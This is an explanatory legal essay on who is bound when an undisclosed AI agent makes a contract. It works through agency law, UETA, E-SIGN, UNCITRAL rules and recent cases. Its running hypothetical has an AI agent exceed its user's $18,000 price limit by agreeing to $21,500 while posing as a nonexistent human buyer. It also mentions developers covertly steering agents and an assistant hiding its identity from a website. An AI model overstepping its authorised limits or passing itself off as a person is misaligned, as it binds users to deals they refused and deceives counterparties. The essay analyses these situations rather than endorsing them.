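# Who Is Bound When an AI Agent Makes a Contract Without Revealing It Is an AI

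## The parties, and the three facts that can be hidden

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for someone by taking actions such as messaging, negotiating and paying. People use AI agents to shop and companies use them to sell, and the other person does not always know that a program is writing the messages. If the exchange ends in a contract, someone has to perform it. In the United States, who that is depends mainly on two bodies of common law. Contract law governs how agreements arise and how parties get out of them, and agency law governs when one person's acts bind another. Judges developed both bodies of law for people and companies, long before software could negotiate.

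Suppose that Maya tells an AI agent to buy her a used van for at most $18,000. It finds one that a man named Ortiz is selling, trades messages with him and agrees on $21,500. It never mentions that it is an AI. Maya is the user, the person for whom the AI agent transacts, and Ortiz is the counterparty. He now expects $21,500 from somebody, and whom he can look to depends partly on how the software presented itself. There are three versions:

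- Version A: the AI agent writes in Maya's own name. Ortiz thinks that Maya is typing.
- Version B: it writes as "Sam Reed", who is buying for someone else and does not name the buyer.
- Version C: it writes as "Sam Reed", who is buying the van for himself.

No Sam Reed exists. The name is a persona, an invented human name under which the software deals.

### The agency triangle

Agency law is easiest to follow if we first suppose that Sam Reed is a real man. Maya asks him to buy her a van, he agrees, and he goes to see Ortiz. Sam is now Maya's legal agent, and she is his principal. US lawyers usually take the definition of agency from section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. Its Restatements summarize case law and are not legislation, though courts often follow them.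 Under section 1.01, Maya must show that she agrees to Sam acting on her behalf and under her control, and Sam must agree to do so. They need no contract, and Maya need not pay Sam.

Control matters as much as consent. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 defamation case in which a sponsor had paid $8,000 to support a website. The sponsor had no right to control what the operator published, so the operator was not the sponsor's agent, whatever benefit the sponsor expected from the money. (Deborah DeMott drafted the Restatement for the institute, which makes her reading of it worth more than most.)

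Agency involves three relationships among three people, as Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains: principal and agent, agent and third party (the counterparty), and principal and third party. Sam, the agent, owes Maya, the principal, loyalty and obedience. Sam also talks with Ortiz, the third party. These two relationships exist to create the third, in which Maya and Ortiz become buyer and seller without ever having spoken to each other.

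The arrangement only works if Ortiz can rely on it. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a regime that always favored principals. Under it, Maya could keep the bargains that turned out well and disown the rest, and no sensible seller would deal with anyone's agent. So the law protects the third party too, in ways that depend on what he knows about the principal.

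If Sam tells Ortiz that he is buying for Maya, she is a disclosed principal, because Ortiz knows that she exists and who she is. Provided Sam has authority, the contract is between Maya and Ortiz, and Sam is ordinarily not a party. If Sam mentions a client but not her name, Maya is an unidentified principal (called "partially disclosed" in older writing), and Sam is ordinarily a party to the contract alongside her. If Sam lets Ortiz believe that he wants the van for himself, Maya is an undisclosed principal. Sam is then a party because he is the only buyer Ortiz knows of, and Maya can also come into the contract under a doctrine with its own limits.

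The reason for these rules is credit risk. A seller who cannot identify the buyer cannot check her reputation or bank balance, so the law lets him hold the person he is dealing with liable as well. Desai and Riedl add that this liability gives Sam a reason to name Maya, because he is normally not liable if he does.

### Three facts, not one

With the software back in Sam's place, Ortiz may not know three things: that a user is behind the deal, who the user is, and that the negotiator is a program.

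| Is it hidden from Ortiz? | A: writes as Maya | B: "Sam Reed", for an unnamed buyer | C: "Sam Reed", for himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a user exists | No | No | Yes |
| Who the user is | No | Yes | Yes |
| That the negotiator is software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest kind of principal | Disclosed | Unidentified | Undisclosed |

The third row is the same in every column, so it cannot distinguish the cases. The undisclosed principal doctrine deals with the first fact. It covers cases where the seller did not know that another buyer stood behind the apparent one, and it applies whether or not the apparent buyer was human. In version A, the AI is undisclosed but the principal is not, since Ortiz knows whose name is on the deal and can look her up. The "disclosure problem" that Riedl and Desai (2025) describe in *AI Agents and the Law* also concerns the first fact. The counterparty needs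 to know about the person behind the software so that he can decide whether to do business with her.

Version A still fits the standard scheme awkwardly. H2O's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a page from an open online casebook, sorts principals by whether the counterparty knows that he is dealing with an agent and whether he knows who the principal is. The casebook marks one of the four combinations "not possible", the one in which the counterparty knows who the principal is but doesn't know that he is dealing with an agent. Version A is that combination. The same would be true if a human assistant answered Maya's email under her name, so the situation is not new, but software makes it cheap and common.

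The facts are not fully independent either. If Ortiz learns in version C that Sam Reed is a program, he also learns that it must be acting for some person, because a program cannot buy a van for itself. Revealing the third fact therefore reveals the first, and version C becomes something like version B. The reverse is not true, because in version B the software has already told Ortiz that it has a client, and he is no closer to guessing that he is talking to a machine.

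A further difficulty in version C, and the most serious, is that Sam Reed does not exist. If he were real, Maya's silence would do Ortiz little harm, since Ortiz would still have the buyer he bargained with. The doctrine depends on that buyer being a real person who can be sued.

### Why software is not a legal agent

In the US, section 3.05 of the Restatement ordinarily allows "any person" to act as an agent. DeMott notes that this includes a minor with minimal physical and mental ability, who could bind an adult principal to a contract that would not bind the minor personally. Maya could, for example, send a fifteen-year-old to buy the van.

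Legally, she could not send a program as her agent. Section 1.04 defines "person", which according to Powell covers individuals, governmental entities, and organizations or other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. In comment e to that section, the institute states that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent, and that "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An instrumentality is a thing a person uses to change her own legal position. The institute puts animals and inanimate objects in the same class. DeMott compares the "electronic agent" (a statutory term for a program that transacts without an individual reviewing each step) to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

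Critics have challenged the reasoning. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, accepts that the exclusion reflects an apparent consensus, but observes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as the technology changes. He also notes that the Restatement cites only one article in support and passes over earlier scholarship on the other side. Powell objects that the drafters were thinking of automated programs, which follow their instructions in a structured setting, and not of autonomous ones, which handle situations that nobody anticipated.

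Powell is right that a 2006 comment about programs that act within fixed constraints describes a 2026 AI agent poorly. But the personhood requirement depends on legal capacity rather than intelligence. A shell company with no employees meets it because a statute gives the company capacity to own things and owe money. No law gives that capacity to the AI agent that outbargains Ortiz, and a better model will fail the requirement for the same reason. Powell would change this by recognizing autonomous systems as persons. As a fallback, Powell points to law professor Shawn Bayern's proposal for a limited liability company that has no members and is controlled by the software, which flexible state company statutes would allow. The company would be a person even though the software is not, so "Sam Reed LLC" could be Maya's legal agent where "Sam Reed" cannot. State legislatures could close that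 route by amending the statutes.

The company that supplies the AI agent could also fill the role of agent, since it already has legal personality. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises the possibility that the customer is the principal and the provider is the customer's agent. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, similarly reasons that if anything can hold delegated authority, and exceed it, it is the provider and not the code. This is coherent, but somebody still has to show the consent and control that section 1.01 requires. A company that sells Maya a subscription has not obviously agreed to buy her a van under her direction. Control over an AI agent is also hard to assign to the user alone. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers exert a persistent and mostly invisible influence over what the software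 does while it is supposedly acting for the user, and that current agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with them.

### Tool or analogy

That leaves a court two ways to handle the van contract. It can treat the AI agent as Maya's tool, or it can accept that the software is not a legal agent and apply the rules of agency by analogy.

On the tool approach, Maya and Ortiz are the only parties, and the messages are Maya's, sent with a machine. According to DeMott, if the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, agency law treats the user as it would if any other instrument had malfunctioned. It does not treat the program like an employee who has gone off on a "frolic" of his own. So the $18,000 limit, which Ortiz never saw, concerns only Maya's use of her tool. If she can escape the contract at all, it will be under ordinary contract rules, such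 as those on mistake.

Several scholars defend this result or attack the alternative. Anthony Bellia thought in 2001 that if bots were called agents with actual authority, nobody could recognize the relationship as one of principal and agent. Bayern, despite his interest in software-run companies, argues that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected behavior by algorithms and introduces ambiguities it is badly equipped to resolve.

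The problem with the tool approach is that it likens the software to a fax machine, which only sends what somebody wrote. Maya did not write "$21,500" and would have refused to. The software chose that number in a negotiation she had delegated so that she would not have to attend to it. Agency law has rules for choices like this. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, points out that under agency law, agents are fully expected to have intelligence and discretion, and to use them at times in ways that directly contradict the principal's instructions. John Fischer argued as early as 1997 that where a principal uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

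Chopra and White made the fullest case for this side in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They suggest that the law could treat such programs as "constructive agents", meaning agents for some purposes even though they do not meet the definition. They also argue for legal personhood as the programs become more independent. In 2017, Lauren Scholz made the same suggestion about constructive agents in work on contracts that algorithms form. A court applying the analogy to the van would ask what limit Maya had authorized, and then whether she had given Ortiz reason to believe that the buyer could go higher.

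Simon Chesterman has the best objection to applying agency law to AI. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law would release the user exactly when the AI behaves most unexpectedly. A human agent would then usually bear the loss, but software cannot, so in practice Ortiz would. A court that adopts the limits on a principal's liability therefore also needs a substitute for the agent's own liability.

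Kolt takes a position between the camps, as do Desai and Riedl, but the two positions differ. Kolt calls AI agents "not mere tools, but actors" and uses agency law to diagnose what can go wrong between people and the software they rely on, but expressly sets aside whether that law legally applies to AI agents. Desai and Riedl insist that AI agents are tools, because software cannot consent and is not deterred by the threat of liability that keeps a human agent honest. They still want engineers to use agency law, "only by analogy", as a guide to the harms they should design against. They warn that describing software as a human-like agent could lead to legal personhood for the software and a liability shield for the companies behind it. They also fault Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and leaving out the third party. Ortiz's problem is a third party's, so Kolt's framework, though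 useful for other purposes, does not tell him whom to sue.

The two approaches differ less than the argument suggests. If the software had paid $17,500, Maya would owe the money under both. They differ on the $21,500, where one starts from the message Ortiz received and the other from the instruction Maya gave.

A recent appellate decision leans toward treating an AI agent as the user's tool. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an injunction that had stopped the AI company Perplexity from letting its browser assistant perform tasks on Amazon for users. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the user does that with the assistant's help. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a computer-crime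 statute, not contract law. Wu explains that it also depended on the assistant running in a browser on the user's own machine. The judges left open whether a provider's control over its agent could change the answer on other facts, and AI agents increasingly run on the provider's servers.

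## Whose act was it: attributing the software's conduct to a person

Ortiz has a message accepting his price of $21,500. To hold Maya to it, he first has to show that the message counts as hers, although she neither wrote nor read it. Lawyers call this step attribution, which means treating a machine's output as the act of a particular person. It comes before any argument about spending limits or deceit, because those arguments matter only if the promise counts as Maya's.

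In the United States, the analysis starts with the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for state legislatures. Every state except New York has enacted a version. UETA has the narrow purpose of preventing courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because the parties made it electronically. It covers private sales as well as business ones (the drafters give the example of Alice selling Bob her car for $2,000 on an auction site). But the drafters insist that it is not a general contracting statute, and they leave fraud, mistake and unconscionability to other law. UETA may therefore attribute the $21,500 message to Maya, but a party could still challenge the contract on those other grounds.

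### The definitions, and a comment about learning machines

Maya's software easily meets the definition of an "electronic agent" in section 2, because it writes and answers messages without an individual's review. An "automated transaction" is one in which, on at least one side, no individual reviews the acts or records in the ordinary course of forming the contract. The drafters give the example of a carmaker whose computer sends an order to a supplier. They count the whole transaction as automated even though an employee of the supplier reads and accepts the order. Ortiz, typing on his phone, is in the same position as that employee.

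Maya could have changed this by reading the messages before they went out. If the software had only drafted the acceptance and she had tapped "send", she would have accepted $21,500 herself and could not dispute that the acceptance was her act.

In the official comment to section 2, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool of the person who employs it. They reason that people are responsible for what their tools do because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". But they add that, within the Act's useful life, artificial intelligence might produce programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they quote a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison about computers that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. If that happens, they write, courts could construe the definition of electronic agent "accordingly, in order to recognize such new capabilities".

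Twenty-seven years later it has more or less happened, and the drafters did not spell out what courts should do about it. Maya's lawyer would argue that tools bind their users because tools have no will, so the rule should not apply to software that works out its own bargaining strategy and is therefore no longer a tool. Ortiz's lawyer would answer that the passage concerns a definition. It invites courts to keep treating learning programs as electronic agents, which are covered by the rest of the Act, and it does not make anyone else responsible for them.

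Ortiz has the better argument. In the prefatory note, the drafters wrote that the actions of machines that people program and use "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the particular transaction. They also expected courts to apply the Act to unforeseen technologies. Excluding the most advanced programs from the Act would leave their messages attributable to no one, which the drafters wanted to prevent. But the comments are guidance, not enacted text, so a court could read this one differently.

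### Agreeing to deal electronically

UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to conduct transactions by electronic means. Under section 5(b), a court looks at the context and the parties' conduct to decide whether they agreed, so no formal agreement is needed. Ortiz advertised the van online and haggled by message, which is more than enough. The drafters thought that handing out a business card with an email address might be enough, at least for the kind of business the card suggests.

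Section 5 requires Ortiz to have agreed to deal electronically, but not to have agreed to deal with software. He therefore can't use it to get out of the sale by objecting that he agreed to write to a person and that nobody asked him about software. The drafters describe the critical element as the intent to conduct a transaction electronically. They used the word "automated" for transactions without human review, and that word does not appear in section 5. Section 5(c) lets a party refuse to deal electronically the next time, but it gives nobody a right to insist on a human.

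The objection would not help him much, because ordinary contract law would then decide whether he had sold the van. Since the van costs more than $500, the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, generally requires a signed writing. The practical difference would be the loss of UETA's rule that electronic messages can satisfy that requirement, and a federal statute on electronic signatures would usually fill that gap.

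### Section 9 and the person behind the machine

Under section 9(a), an electronic record, such as a text message, is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". This reads like a tautology, but the drafters explain in the comment that a person's acts include those of her human agents and her electronic agent. They wanted to ensure that nobody would attribute a record to the machine when a person was "operating or programing" it.

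They give three examples of purchase orders that are attributable to a person. She may type her name in an emailed order, or her employee may type it for her, with authority. Her computer may also issue an order bearing her name, having been programmed by her to order goods when inventory data fall within particular parameters.

The ordering computer most resembles Maya's software, but she would point out that the computer stayed within its parameters, while her software exceeded its limit by $3,500. That difference probably doesn't matter at this stage. The drafters' comment to section 10 classes an electronic agent's own error as a system error and ordinarily leaves it to the law of mistake. A party pleads mistake to escape a contract that would otherwise bind her, so the drafters must have assumed that the erroneous message was attributable to the user.

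The drafters' examples suggest that they regarded the computer as a tool, because the employee types the name "pursuant to authority" but the computer's example has no such condition. Another reading favors Maya. The drafters say that section 9 leaves existing rules of attribution alone, so someone who compares software to a human agent could infer from the employee's example that software, too, binds its user only when it has authority.

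The phrase "operating or programing" causes more trouble today than it did in 1999. In the drafters' examples, one business does both. Maya operates an AI agent that another company programmed and that may run on that company's servers. If programming alone were enough, the developer would be the buyer of every van its customers' software agreed to buy, which nobody intends. The prefatory note points to the user, which makes sense because Maya wanted a van and the developer did not. The wording could still cover a developer whose choices, rather than the customer's request, produced the deal.

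Attribution also has to be proved. Section 9 allows proof "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure worked. The drafters mention numerical codes and encryption keys, and had in mind a defendant who blames a hacker. If a thief took over Maya's account and bought the van, the thief's messages would not be hers, even if they carried her name. The useful evidence for Ortiz would be the account the messages came from, the payment card attached to it and the provider's logs.

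Maya may not have to pay even if the message is proved to be hers, because under section 9(b) a court determines the effect of an attributed record from the context and other law.

### Must Ortiz know that he is dealing with a machine?

Under section 14(1), which covers automated transactions, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. According to the comment, no human needs to intend the contract at the moment it is made, because the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

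Paragraph (2) covers Ortiz, a human dealing with a program. It begins with a broad rule that an electronic agent and an individual can make a contract by interacting. The word "including" then introduces one such interaction, in which the individual does something he could have refused to do, and knows or ought to know that the electronic agent will complete the deal as a result. Ortiz knew that saying yes would complete a sale, but he did not know that an electronic agent would be completing it.

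If the phrase states a condition, section 14(2) does not cover a hidden AI. This reading has some support. Read alone, the opening words are so general that the rest seems unnecessary, and courts are reluctant to treat statutory words as surplus. The drafters were also not thinking about software that passes as Sam Reed. In all of the comment's examples under this paragraph, someone clicks through a website, which they could hardly mistake for a person.

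But "including" normally introduces an example of what a rule covers, and drafters who want a condition write "if" or "provided that". The example was useful because in 1999 people doubted whether a click on "I agree" could make a contract at all. Also, if Ortiz had used his own AI agent to sell the van, paragraph (1) would validate the contract even though neither he nor Maya knew anything about the exchange. It would be strange if taking part in person and understanding every term made the contract harder to form.

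The states have kept the word. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, the state's version of section 14, reproduces the drafters' text, as does the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* in the code as it stood in August 2026. So the better view is that a contract can form under section 14(2) even though Ortiz did not know about the machine.

Even a court that disagreed would have no reason to declare the contract void, because Section 14 removes an objection to automated contracts, and the common law governs transactions outside it. If Maya argued that there was no contract because Ortiz didn't know about her software, she would be relying on her own side's concealment to avoid paying him. Ortiz may well have a remedy for the concealment, but under the law of deception, which UETA does not change.

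### The federal condition: "legally attributable"

Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN, in 2000. It matters most in New York, because a state that enacts the uniform version of UETA can largely displace the federal rules. E-SIGN borrows much of UETA's vocabulary, and Whitaker (2001), in *ESIGN & the UETA*, found only an immaterial difference in wording between the two definitions of "electronic agent".

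E-SIGN's rule on automated contracts differs from UETA's. Under section 101(h) of E-SIGN, a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, so long as the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Ortiz needs to establish that attribution, but E-SIGN has no counterpart to section 9 of UETA, which provides a way to do so. Because E-SIGN requires the action to be "legally" attributable, he must look to other law, but the statute does not specify which.

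If software is treated as a tool, the condition is easy to meet, because whatever the tool does is the user's act. Under the agency analogy, an agent's act is attributable to the principal only if the agent had actual or apparent authority, so the $21,500 message might not meet the condition. Congress did not choose between these views. E-SIGN does rule out the argument that a contract is invalid simply because a machine made it, but Maya's better arguments don't rely on that claim.

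### The United Nations rule

The Model Law on Automated Contracting answers the question that Congress left open. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislatures (UNCITRAL, 2025). It covers systems that do not always produce the same output from the same input, so its drafters, unlike UETA's, were writing with AI in mind.

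Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, for instance in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure governs. Maya and Ortiz have no such agreement, so the fallback rule in paragraph 2 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

The guide explains that this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. It lists factors that may help to identify that person:

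- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operational parameters and the action
- who derived the benefit or value
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usages and the practices that the parties have established between them

Maya deployed the software and stood to get the van. Control is divided, since she set the task and the price limit while the developer determined how the software negotiates. Lee's concern about developers' hidden influence, discussed earlier, is about control. A developer that steered customers' software toward sellers who paid it a commission would also share the benefit. On ordinary facts, though, the factors strongly favor attributing the purchase to Maya. Her actual state of mind is irrelevant, so she need not have known about the individual steps.

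The words "for that purpose" limit attribution, though the guide does not discuss this limit much. Maya used the software to buy a van, which it did. If she had asked it only to compare prices and it had bought a van anyway, she could argue that she never used it for the purpose of making a contract. Ortiz would answer with paragraph 3, under which nobody can deny attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". Whether the software did its task badly or did a different task is a question of degree, but overspending on the van she asked for counts as doing the task badly.

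UNCITRAL keeps attribution separate from liability. Paragraph 4 leaves the legal consequences to other law, and the optional Article 8 would let a user disavow some outputs that she could not reasonably have expected. The Model Law does not require anyone to disclose that a system is automated, although Article 9 preserves any such duty found elsewhere. The guide lists disclosures discussed during the drafting, and it separates the identity of the party deploying the system from notice that the system is automated. Not knowing about Maya is likewise different from not knowing about the machine, but neither kind of ignorance on Ortiz's part affects attribution under Article 7.

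The guide adds that Article 7 "is not intended to displace the law of agency", and notes that the person using the system may be using it on behalf of another person. Suppose Maya had been buying the van for her employer. Article 7 would attribute the software's actions to Maya, and agency law, which still operates between persons, would then attribute them to her employer. The guide describes automated systems as tools without independent will or legal personality, which leaves little room for treating the software itself as an agent.

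A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Neither the United States nor the European Union has enacted this one, and no other country appears to have done so. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time UNCITRAL adopted the newer one. An American judge could cite Article 7 as evidence of international consensus, but not as authority.

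### What courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on a case like Maya's, but the nearest decisions address parts of the problem. In the oldest, *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver's policy had lapsed because he had not paid the premium. He then had an accident in which someone died, told his insurance agent about it and paid. State Farm's computer reinstated the policy, backdated to before the accident. The company argued that this was a machine's error, but the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the company to the reinstatement. The judges reasoned that a computer acts only on the information and directions its human programmers give it: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault."

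That reasoning holds up less well today than the result does. Nobody at the developer, let alone Maya, directed her software to offer $21,500 the way State Farm's staff set up their billing system. State Farm also knew about the accident when it reinstated the policy, and the court held that it had waived its right to rely on the lapse. So the case supports holding a business to its machine's mistake when its own people created the conditions for it, but gives less support for binding a consumer to a choice her software made.

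British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, reached a similar result for a modern chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare afterward, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the information. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

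*Moffatt* is the clearest rejection so far of the defense that the AI is responsible rather than the company using it. But tribunal decisions of this kind do not bind other courts. The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot could change the terms of a contract. And nobody had to work out whose chatbot it was, because the airline had put it on its own website under its own name.

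*Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007) comes closer to the question of whether a contract was formed. Suzanne Shell's website carried a notice that anyone who copied its pages entered into a contract and owed $5,000 per page. The Internet Archive's crawler, a program that copies websites for a public archive, copied the site dozens of times, and Shell claimed payment. The Archive replied that no human there had seen or accepted the terms. A federal court in Colorado dismissed several of Shell's other claims but let the contract claim proceed, because it could not decide on the pleadings alone whether a contract existed. The parties settled before the court resolved that question.

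*Shell* shows at most that the absence of a human reader did not defeat the claim at the outset. The crawler could not have understood the notice, but an AI agent can read a seller's terms, ask for a lower price and accept, which makes it harder for its user to say that her side never engaged with them. It is unsettled whose knowledge counts when a legal rule depends on what a party knew. UNCITRAL considered a rule on the point and left the question to judges, and in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge.

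### Amazon's complaint about an unannounced AI

Only one of these disputes involved an AI agent that did not announce itself. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, in which the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity in August 2026, arose partly because Amazon could not tell Perplexity's assistant from a human shopper. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" in Amazon's store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to identify the assistant in its user-agent string, the line of text by which a browser identifies itself to a website, which would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

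Amazon sued Perplexity under federal and California computer-access laws. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the district court granted an injunction on March 9, 2026, because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. On appeal, the question became who was accessing the site. According to the opinion, as reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds Perplexity agentic Assistant did not likely*, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

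The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They wrote that however advanced the assistant was, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that the rest of the claim against Perplexity then failed because the only person accessing Amazon was the user.

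The ruling helps Ortiz in one respect. Although the software did not identify itself, the court treated the customer, not the software or its developer, as the one using the site. A court that took the same approach to the van would say that Maya was the one negotiating.

It would have to take that step on its own, however, because the holding covers only computer access. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort. They also relied on the rule of lenity, which requires courts to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, and worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. Those concerns don't apply to a dispute over a contract for a van, which carries no criminal penalty.

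The emphasis on where the software runs should not carry over to contract law either. Which machine contacted which is a sensible question about computer access, but it matters less for contracts. Under section 15 of UETA, a message ordinarily counts as sent from the sender's place of business, or from her home if she has none, and the drafters remark that the location of the computer system may have nothing to do with the transaction. If Maya's AI agent moved from her laptop to the developer's servers, the developer might become the one who "accesses" Amazon, but that would not make it the buyer of the van.

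Being treated as the actor can also expose a person to liability. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting alongside McCarthy, asks where the decision leaves those users if Perplexity is not liable. He also expects courts to examine what each provider does to help its customers and to treat the provider as the actor if it does too much, though no one yet knows how much is too much.

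On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon also amended its complaint in the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now alleges that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something the company told the Ninth Circuit. The appellate ruling depended on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's, so new evidence about the servers could matter a good deal. The district court does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December.

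### Whether legislators will change the rule

American legislators have not replaced the 1999 scheme, and no proposal to rewrite UETA's attribution rule appears close to enactment. Ropes & Gray sees growing federal and state interest in legislation on AI agents, but its discussion concerns access to computer systems.

In the European Union, national law mostly decides who is party to a contract, and no general EU rule attributes an AI agent's messages to its user. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, concerned compensation for harm, not the making of contracts. The European Law Institute, a private body similar to the American Law Institute, has drafted model rules on digital assistants in consumer contracts. Like UNCITRAL's text, they need a legislature to adopt them. For now, American and European courts must apply rules written for simpler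 programs.

### Whose message Ortiz received

In version A the software wrote as Maya, so attribution is straightforward. Her computer sent an acceptance with her name on it, much as in the UETA drafters' purchase-order example. She can dispute what the message obliges her to do, but she will struggle to show that it wasn't hers.

In version B, "Sam Reed" said that he was buying for a client. Once Ortiz has traced the account to Maya, that statement is hers as well, and the client she mentioned was in effect herself. If Sam were a real agent for an unnamed buyer, Ortiz could ordinarily hold both of them to the contract. But attribution lets him hold only Maya to it, because she is the only person behind the messages.

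The signature is slightly harder to attribute to Maya. Under UETA, an electronic signature is a symbol or process that a person executes or adopts with the intent to sign. The symbol need not be the person's legal name, but Maya may never have seen the name "Sam Reed", and she could deny having adopted it. Ortiz answers that she adopted the process when she set the software to close a purchase for her, and that the software chose the symbol. This fits the drafters' view that intention comes from using the machine, though their example was a computer that used its owner's name or other identifying information.

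The tool approach matters most in Version C. If the messages are Maya's, she negotiated for herself under an alias, and the common law generally holds people to contracts they make under assumed names. Ortiz only had the wrong name for the person he was dealing with. A court that reasons by analogy with a human agent would instead distinguish Sam Reed, the apparent buyer, from Maya, whom Ortiz had never heard of, and it would need the undisclosed principal doctrine to make her a party to the contract.

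## When the counterparty does not know that a user exists

If a court treats Maya and "Sam Reed" as two people, then Ortiz agreed to sell his van to Sam and never agreed to anything with Maya. Common-law courts can still bring her into the contract through the undisclosed principal doctrine. Suppose again that Sam is a real man, and that this time he keeps to his instructions: Maya allows him $18,000, and he agrees to pay Ortiz $17,500 without mentioning her. (The American Law Institute has a separate rule, section 2.06 of the Restatement, for agents of undisclosed principals who act without actual authority.)

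### How the doctrine works

Section 6.03 of the Restatement applies when an agent with actual authority, meaning power that rests on what the principal has told him, makes a contract for a principal and the other side has no notice that the principal exists. Sam and Ortiz are parties to the contract for the van, and so is Maya unless the contract excludes her. She and Ortiz then have broadly the same rights and duties toward each other as if she had bought the van in person. If nobody pays, Ortiz can sue Sam, and he can also sue Maya once he finds out about her. If Ortiz refuses to hand over the van, either Sam or Maya can sue him.

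Ortiz did not know about Maya, so he could hardly have relied on her credit, but he does not have to show that he did. In *Standard Oil Co. of Cal. v. Doneux*, a California court gave the basic rule that an undisclosed principal, when discovered, is liable for the agent's authorized contracts. Maya also cannot avoid liability by having paid Sam. The Estate Agents Authority, which regulates property agents in Hong Kong, explains in *Undisclosed principals* that a principal who gives her agent the price still owes it if the agent fails to pass it on.

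English law reaches much the same result. The usual authority is *Siu Yin Kwan and Another v Eastern Insurance Co Ltd*, which the Privy Council in London decided in December 1993 on an appeal from Hong Kong. A typhoon had capsized a ship and two of its crew had died. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, their representatives won $242,000 in damages against the owner, Axelson. But the policy that covered the crew's employer did not name Axelson, because its agents had taken out the policy in their own name. The Privy Council held the insurer liable to the undisclosed principal anyway. Lord Lloyd summarized the law in five points:

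- An undisclosed principal can sue and be sued on a contract that the agent made within his actual authority.
- The agent must have intended to act for the principal.
- The agent can also sue and be sued.
- Any defense that the third party has against the agent also works against the principal.
- The contract may exclude the principal, expressly or by implication.

Courts already infer the required intention from the surrounding business dealings, which makes the requirement less awkward to apply to software. In *MSH Ltd v HCS Ltd* (2025), in the High Court of England and Wales, the seller of a cargo of Colombian nut coke denied that HCS was the undisclosed principal of the buyer, CTW. CTW and HCS had no written agency agreement, but the judge, Foxton, inferred the intention from how they worked together. HCS supplied the finance, and CTW's invoices charged HCS for "facilitation" or a share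 of the proceeds, never for the price of goods. He also thought it unhelpful to describe HCS's burden of proof as heavy. For an AI agent, the equivalent evidence would be its task, the payment card it was going to use and the delivery address.

### Contracts that exclude a hidden principal

Some contracts depend on who the other party is. If a client commissions a portrait from a named painter, the painter's undisclosed principal can't take the painter's place. The Estate Agents Authority gives another example, a promise to lend money to the agent personally.

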